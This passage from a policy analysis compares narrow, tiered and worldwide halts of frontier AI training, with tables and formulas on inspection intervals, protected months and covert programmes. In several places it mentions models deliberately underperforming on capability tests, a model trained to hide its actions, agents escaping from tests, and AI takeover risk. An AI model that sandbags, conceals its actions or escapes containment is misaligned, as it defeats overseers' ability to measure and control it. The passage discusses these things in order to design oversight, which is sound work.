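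The rival might also speed up, perhaps because it has hired staff from the halted company. If it works 20% faster, it crosses the trigger after about 10.8 weeks, and nobody outside finds out until week 12. A six-week interval is therefore about right for the first check but too long for later ones. The table applies the halving rule, with s set at 1.2, to a rival that keeps working at its old speed.

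| Check | Week | Remaining gap | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.4 | 7.6 weeks | After 3.2 weeks |
| Second | 8.6 | 4.4 weeks | After 1.8 weeks |
| Third | 10.4 | 2.6 weeks | After 1.1 weeks |
| Fourth | 11.5 | 1.5 weeks | Training stops while the regulator decides |

This example assumes that training stops once the gap is under two weeks, but present tests aren't that precise. Two weeks is about half a point on the Epoch index, which is smaller than the margins of error. If a test could be wrong by a month, the regulator should stop training about six weeks before the estimated crossing. In this example, it would stop training at the second check, and the rival would lose about three weeks of training that it could have done safely.

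A new pretraining run can produce a large jump in capability, so evaluators also need to test at set points in a run, regardless of the date. Amodei would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy called for a new assessment after a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold or after six months of further tuning. Six months would be far too long for a rival three months behind, which could catch up before the next assessment.

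The duties could increase in stages:

- **More than three months away:** the developer reports each run above 10²⁶ FLOP two weeks before it starts, and evaluators work on site.
- **Less than three months away:** evaluators test saved copies during training. The developer also has to wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic already waits 14.
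- **Within the test's margin of error:** training stops until the regulator has reviewed the results.
- **At the trigger:** the developer stops within 24 hours and moves to the top tier.

A regulator could also slow a rival before stopping it. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. It treats the remaining 5%, plus what companies would learn from the safety work, as equivalent to using 10% to make models more capable. For a company that normally uses half its computing power that way, this is a fivefold cut. If, as Gan assumes, quadrupling computing power doubles research speed, the company's research would run at about 45% of its old speed, and a 13-week gap would take 29 weeks to close.

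Evaluators should warn the regulator on the day a result suggests a model has crossed the trigger, and send the full results within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would also give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, according to Fist and colleagues. Anthropic's suggested rules allow 15 days for serious security incidents, which is too long for this purpose.

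### How the IAEA divides its effort

The IAEA also relates the frequency of its checks to how fast a country could move. These are its standard planning figures:

| Material | Time needed to turn it into bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | About 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

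The IAEA's detection-time goals are no shorter than the conversion times, so a country might finish converting its material before inspectors noticed. The agency relies partly on the risk of discovery to deter cheating. The halving rule is stricter because it is meant to stop a developer before it crosses the trigger.

The IAEA also varies its effort by country. It makes fewer routine inspections in a country once it has concluded, after wider checks under the Additional Protocol, that all nuclear material there is in peaceful use. Countries with very little nuclear material are exempt from most routine inspections, much like developers in the lowest tier.

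Before 1991, the IAEA's inspection effort in a country depended mainly on how much nuclear material and how many facilities the country declared. Inspectors therefore spent much of their time in Canada, West Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries, while Iraq built a secret programme. The IAEA now also considers how each country might plausibly obtain a bomb. Russia and some other members objected to this in the early 2010s, partly because they feared that political judgements would decide which countries were inspected more.

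A company on the watch list could make the same complaint. The AI Futures Project warns that a government can use rules based on judgement to punish a company it dislikes, whereas limits on computing power apply to everyone equally. Publishing the criteria in advance and letting companies appeal to a court would reduce that risk.

### Where the scheme could fail

A dangerous developer might not be on the list. DeepSeek's R1, which nearly matched xAI's Grok 3, was trained with only 4% of the computation limit suggested above. The regulator should therefore test every prominent new model, however much computation its training used. It can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. These tests would still miss a small, efficient laboratory that releases nothing, which the regulator would probably learn of only from an employee or a supplier.

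Testing every small developer in advance would cost too much. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, already calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because only large companies can absorb its fixed costs. The tiered scheme partly addresses his objection by putting the lowest tier's routine duties on chip sellers and cloud providers.

Foreign developers may refuse to take part. An American regulator could bar them from selling in the United States and limit their access to American chips, but neither measure would let it see their unreleased models. The regulator should therefore assume that these developers are closer to the trigger than their public models suggest. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a purely American scheme could not safely run for much longer than that. The best remedy would be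 for Beijing to keep its own list with the same trigger, and for the two regulators to exchange test results.

A developer might also try to stay just below the trigger. This is harmless if its models really are less capable, since the regulator wanted it to stop there. The danger is that a model deliberately scores badly. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should reveal hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's records for signs that it had taught the model to underperform.

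The choice of measure matters too. OpenAI favours using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore keep its perplexity within the permitted limit while making its model more dangerous in other ways. Private tests of the ability that triggered the halt would be harder to game.

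Written reports would offer less protection. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. Companies might also choose the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic would prevent this with a system for rating and assigning evaluators.

Trailing developers have the opposite incentive. Alaga and Schuett point out that such developers might want to trigger a pause to catch up. The temptation would be stronger here because only the leader stops at first. The regulator should therefore set the tests before anyone knows who will fail them, and should not let competitors run them.

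Secrets could leak between competitors through the evaluators or the run reports. Each company should have its own team of evaluators, and only the regulator should see results from all of them. Rivals need to know that a model has crossed the trigger, but not how its developer trained it. If a third party passed on that warning, it would also ease one of Alaga and Schuett's main worries, that direct cooperation could break antitrust law. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A halt required by law would carry less antitrust risk for the companies than one they arranged among themselves.

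The list would be sensitive. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November, and news that it was one check away from a halt would probably move the price. Evaluators would have to be banned from trading AI companies' shares. Anthropic might also have to tell its investors about a halt, so the regulator shouldn't count on keeping the halt secret for long.

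## When is a narrow halt that is easy to check worth its weaker protection?

A watch list can stretch the protection from a few months to most of a year. A worldwide halt could protect for years, but it takes longer to set up. To compare them, suppose the governments involved have already agreed, so that only the workings of each halt matter. Count a month as protected if nobody anywhere is training a model at or beyond the trigger level. The expected number of protected months is roughly

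E = q × (T − S)

Here S is the start-up delay after a model crosses the trigger, T is the month in which protection runs out even if everyone bound by the halt obeys it, and q is the chance that the halt holds or that inspectors catch a breach in time to stop it.

The values below are illustrative.

| | Single-developer halt | Tiered halt | Worldwide halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up delay (S) | 0.5 months | 0.5 months | 12 months |
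| Protection runs out (T) | Month 3 | Month 9 | Month 60 |
| Chance that it holds (q) | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Expected protected months (E) | 2.3 | 6.8 | 29 |

The single-developer halt ends when an American rival catches up, and the tiered halt when a Chinese developer does. A worldwide halt leaves no developer outside, so T is the date on which governments plan to end it, here five years after the trigger. The 60% combines a 70% chance that governments openly stick to the agreement, a 30% chance that some country runs a covert programme, and a 50% chance that inspectors catch such a programme in time:

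q = 0.7 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.6

The formula gives a failed halt no credit. That is reasonable for a single-developer halt, because the company already has the dangerous model and could train it further on the first day of cheating. But the formula undervalues a worldwide agreement that works for three years and then collapses.

With these values, the worldwide halt gives about 13 times as many protected months as the single-developer halt, for 40 to 50 times the work. The narrow halt therefore takes less work per protected month. But a regulator can't extend its protection to a fourth month by hiring more inspectors, because the rivals' progress sets the limit.

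### Where the ranking flips

The next table changes one input at a time until the worldwide halt is no better than the tiered one.

| Input | Value above | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Planned end of the worldwide halt | Month 60 | Month 23 |
| Start-up delay of the worldwide halt | 12 months | 49 months |
| Chance that governments openly keep it | 70% | 17% |
| Chance of a covert programme that inspectors miss | 15% | 80% |
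| Time before a Chinese developer catches up under the tiered halt | 9 months | 36 months |

Most of these break-even values are far from plausible. For example, no published estimate gives the United States a three-year margin over China. The exception is the planned length of the halt, since governments might well agree to only two years at first. If setting up the checks took one of those years, a domestic watch list would have worked about as well.

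The choice between the two narrower halts depends on how far the leader is ahead of other American companies. If the nearest American rival needed more than about eight months to catch up, a watch list would add little protection, because a Chinese developer would catch up at around the same time. At today's margins of two to three months, the watch list roughly triples the protection.

The formula makes a slow start look more tolerable than it is, because it counts the months before a halt as unprotected but leaves out that frontier AI keeps advancing and the danger grows during them. In Gan's scenario, which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, the 18 months of full-speed development carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. Three-quarters of the cumulative danger falls in the last three months. If the trigger is the start of the 18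 months and nothing slows development before the worldwide halt, Gan's equations imply the following.

| Start-up delay | Chance of catastrophe before the halt starts | Expected protected months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5% | 35 |
| 6 months | 4% | 31 |
| 12 months | 15% | 25 |
| 18 months | 75% | 6 |

An 18-month delay, the top of the range Kokotajlo gave for building monitored data centres, therefore makes the worldwide halt slightly worse than the tiered one. This result depends on a very pessimistic estimate of the total danger. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%. If the total danger were 10%, a worldwide halt that started after 18 months would still give about 23 protected months.

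### How much safety work fits into the time?

Protected months are only useful if somebody uses them. Gan asks how productive safety research has to be to keep the monthly danger under a ceiling of about 1.6% for each of three companies. The final model in the scenario is about 57 times too dangerous for that ceiling. Removing the excess takes at least 17.2 months with all computing power on safety research, if the research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply. Development itself takes 18 months, so a halt that delays it by D months needs a productivity of at least

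a = 17.2 ÷ (18 + D)

relative to that estimate. A three-month delay requires at least 82% of the estimated productivity, a nine-month delay 64%, and a four-year delay only 26%. If safety research turned out to be half as productive as estimated, the delay would have to be at least 16 months, which is longer than either narrow halt is likely to last.

A workable plan needs more than these minimums. With a 12-month delay, the minimum is 57%, but the simplest policy that Gan shows to work needs 69%. The case for a worldwide halt is therefore strongest if safety research is hard. If the research is easy, nine months might be enough, provided every developer adopts the results.

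The timing of a halt also matters. The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late in the transition than early, because more capable models could help with the research. A low trigger starts a halt earlier, so the halt may protect for just as long as a later one but achieve less.

### One company's fault, or a danger at every company?

All of this assumes that any developer at the trigger level would be dangerous. That is clearly true for some trigger abilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks, because a rival's model with the same skill could do the same damage.

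Other dangers are specific to one company, and they make the strongest case for a narrow halt. A mistake in the company's training program might teach a model to hide its actions, or poor security might let thieves copy the weights. Rivals can reach the same capability without recreating these dangers, so how soon they catch up doesn't matter. If the repair takes six months, halting that one developer protects for those six months, and halting everyone else would burden them without adding protection.

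The incidents of 2026 could be explained by faults at individual companies or by a problem they share. OpenAI attributed its September pause to a configuration error, which another company might not have made. But agents had escaped from tests at Anthropic as well, which suggests a wider problem with training or containment. A regulator could halt the first company at once and then look for the same behaviour in its rivals' models. Finding it would be a reason to widen the halt, but its absence would be weaker evidence that the rivals are safe, because a less capable model may behave well only because it can't yet do anything worse.

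### The positions

MIRI wants a worldwide halt because it thinks superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, it estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused. If the United States and China agreed to halt but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it estimates that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

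MIRI would also halt training before a dangerous model exists, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce one. Once one exists, governments have to control its use as well as training, which requires more invasive checks. In the formula's terms, MIRI wants to finish the start-up before the clock starts. It concedes that the political will is missing and suggests building up in stages, beginning with transparency.

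A sudden discovery could undo such an agreement. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size would make 375,000 hidden chips as useful as 2.7 million, which is another reason for MIRI's limits on research.

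The AI Futures Project would start with a halt in the United States and extend it to other countries later. It thinks China might follow, and if China came close to overtaking, the United States could speed up again. But the group doesn't think domestic action is enough. In its worked example, a good domestic regime cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead.

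Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) gives the group's latest view. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that Washington is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei seems to him to imply that domestic measures could make the risk very small, but Lifland thinks reducing it that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

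The newsletter post *America First* is more optimistic about acting alone. It argues that if Chinese developers depend on American models, an American slowdown might be "nearly as effective" as a global one and come much faster. The post acknowledges that this is speculation and calls for measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. That measurement would matter a lot because the time Chinese developers would need to catch up is very sensitive to how much they slow down.

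Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want to prepare now and restrict as little as possible. They are unsure how much automated research will speed up AI, and they worry that a public backlash could produce crude measures such as bans on new data centres. Fist and colleagues would first define the level at which automated research becomes dangerous. If a company crossed that level, the government would encourage it to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work and wider use of existing models.

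Fist and Khan also want to avoid rules that put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. A single-developer halt could easily do that, because a company that expects to stop alone has a reason not to test its models too thoroughly. MIRI would presumably reply that a model may cross the danger level before anyone has measured it. Still, preparation helps every other plan by shortening the time needed to start it.

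*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that Beijing will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should offer a mutual deal and be ready to threaten "throttling" if China refuses. An earlier essay in Lawfare explains that second place could mean annihilation in a war against an opponent with unassailable, AI-powered military dominance. Carrying out the threat by tightening chip controls would also lengthen the American lead, so a narrow halt would last longer even if the threat failed to produce a deal.

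The threat of chip controls may be weakening. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* points out that China still wants American chips badly enough to smuggle them but is investing heavily in its own. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says a middle path between deal-making and robust enforcement is more likely than either. Partly enforced controls would be a weak threat. Pressure could also backfire by persuading Beijing to hide some chips from inspectors.

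Some people doubt that a slowdown of any scope would hold. John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar in *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* that he didn't see how meaningful restrictions could work unless governments and the major laboratories moved in the same direction. They weren't doing so in September, when Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Companies have similar incentives. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI's safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

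Another objection is that even a halt that holds for a while may leave the halted side worse off. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a "blunder" to halt progress and resume later from a worse position. He prefers pacing, which means adjusting the speed of development to what institutions can handle, though he complains that nobody has agreed how it would work. His objection is serious for a single-developer halt, which may do little more than change who leads, but much weaker for a worldwide halt that others obey, because everyone resumes in roughly the same relative position as before.

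The sceptics are mostly right about today's incentives, but part of their case is about whether governments would adopt a halt at all. Once the two governments had agreed to one, they could compel their companies to comply. The worldwide halt needs only a 17% chance that the governments openly keep the agreement to match the tiered halt.

### A narrow halt as a bridge

A government could halt the leading developer immediately and use the time to prepare a wider halt. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested something similar for the industry. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established".

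The bridge has to last until the wider halt is ready. The table shows how many months would remain uncovered.

| Bridge | Lasts until | Worldwide halt ready in 6 months | In 12 months | In 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | Month 3 | 3 months uncovered | 9 | 15 |
| Tiered halt | Month 9 | None | 3 | 9 |
| All American developers | Month 12 | None | None | 6 |

A single-developer halt is too short to cover any of these start-up times. A tiered halt works if the preparation goes well, and stopping all American developers gives a few more months, but none of the three covers 18 months.

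A bridge also makes the later worldwide halt harder to cheat, because it reduces the ordinary training done beforehand. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind when the American leader crosses the trigger, and later becomes the core of a hidden project that trains at 16% of the developer's old speed. If the worldwide halt began that day, the project would need about three years to reach the trigger. If everyone kept training for three months first, it would need only about 19 months. After six months it would need none, because the developer would already have reached the trigger. At that speed, each month of ordinary training before the halt saves a future violator about six months of hidden training.

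With a tiered halt in place, the same developer might take nine months to close the gap. If the worldwide halt began after six months, a hidden project would still be two months' worth of progress short of the trigger, and it would need about a year to make that progress.

Governments could close the remaining gap by starting the worldwide halt sooner, with cruder checks. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside the leading companies and can read their messages, code and job logs. The article argues that inspectors would need no new technology, because many companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes. The United States could begin at home and then offer China the same arrangement. Companies would lose trade secrets, but according to the article,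 states can steal most of those anyway.

This would probably work well at declared laboratories. The article is less convincing on hidden laboratories, because it relies mainly on compute accounting, which has trouble tracking smuggled and resold chips. Switching off most chips for a few months could partly make up for that weakness, but it would be expensive.

The bridge could also fail politically. Rivals that win the halted company's customers would have a reason to oppose a wider halt, which would take away their advantage. A watch list weakens that motive because the rivals on it know they are next. Beijing might wait, since each month of an American halt would help its developers catch up. A government that wants a bridge should therefore start the international talks before it needs them. Those talks have begun, but the L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks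 with China* (2026) reported in mid-November that they had yet to produce many tangible results.

### False assurance

A worldwide halt with poor checks could be worse than a narrow one. Developers that keep agreements would stop, so the only one still training might be one that broke the agreement, and the others would have given up the chance to stay ahead of it.

A worldwide halt would also remove a useful warning. Under a tiered halt, Chinese developers keep releasing models, so American testers can see the gap closing and the US government can change its policy. Under a worldwide halt, nobody releases a stronger model, so testers can't tell a developer that has stopped from one that is keeping a new model secret.

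The first formula counts an undetected violation as zero, which ignores this harm. To include it, let u be the chance that inspectors miss a covert programme, and let f be the harm of a month in which a violator trains alone, compared with the benefit of a protected month. With a 70% chance that governments openly keep the agreement and 48 months of planned protection,

E = 0.7 × 48 × (1 − u − f × u)

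The tiered halt becomes the better choice once u exceeds 40% if the harm and the benefit are equal, or 16% if the harm is four times the benefit. The first table assumed that u is 15%, so in the second case the worldwide halt would be only slightly better.

The quality of the search therefore matters more than it first appeared to in the model. Inspectors who need three months to respond stop 32% of year-long covert runs with the weaker of the two searches described earlier, and 76% with the stronger. If there is a 30% chance that a covert programme exists, u is 20% with the weaker search and 7% with the stronger. A government that considers a lone violator four times as bad as a protected month is good should accept a worldwide halt only with the stronger search.

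Even with good inspectors, leaders could have to choose, as MIRI acknowledges, between the risk that a covert project succeeds and the risk of ending the agreement and building the technology themselves. They would choose badly if inspectors told them only that they had found no violation. It would be more useful for inspectors to report the size of the largest hidden cluster they could not rule out, since a project with 1.5 million chips, for example, would close a six-month gap in about half the time of one with 375,000.
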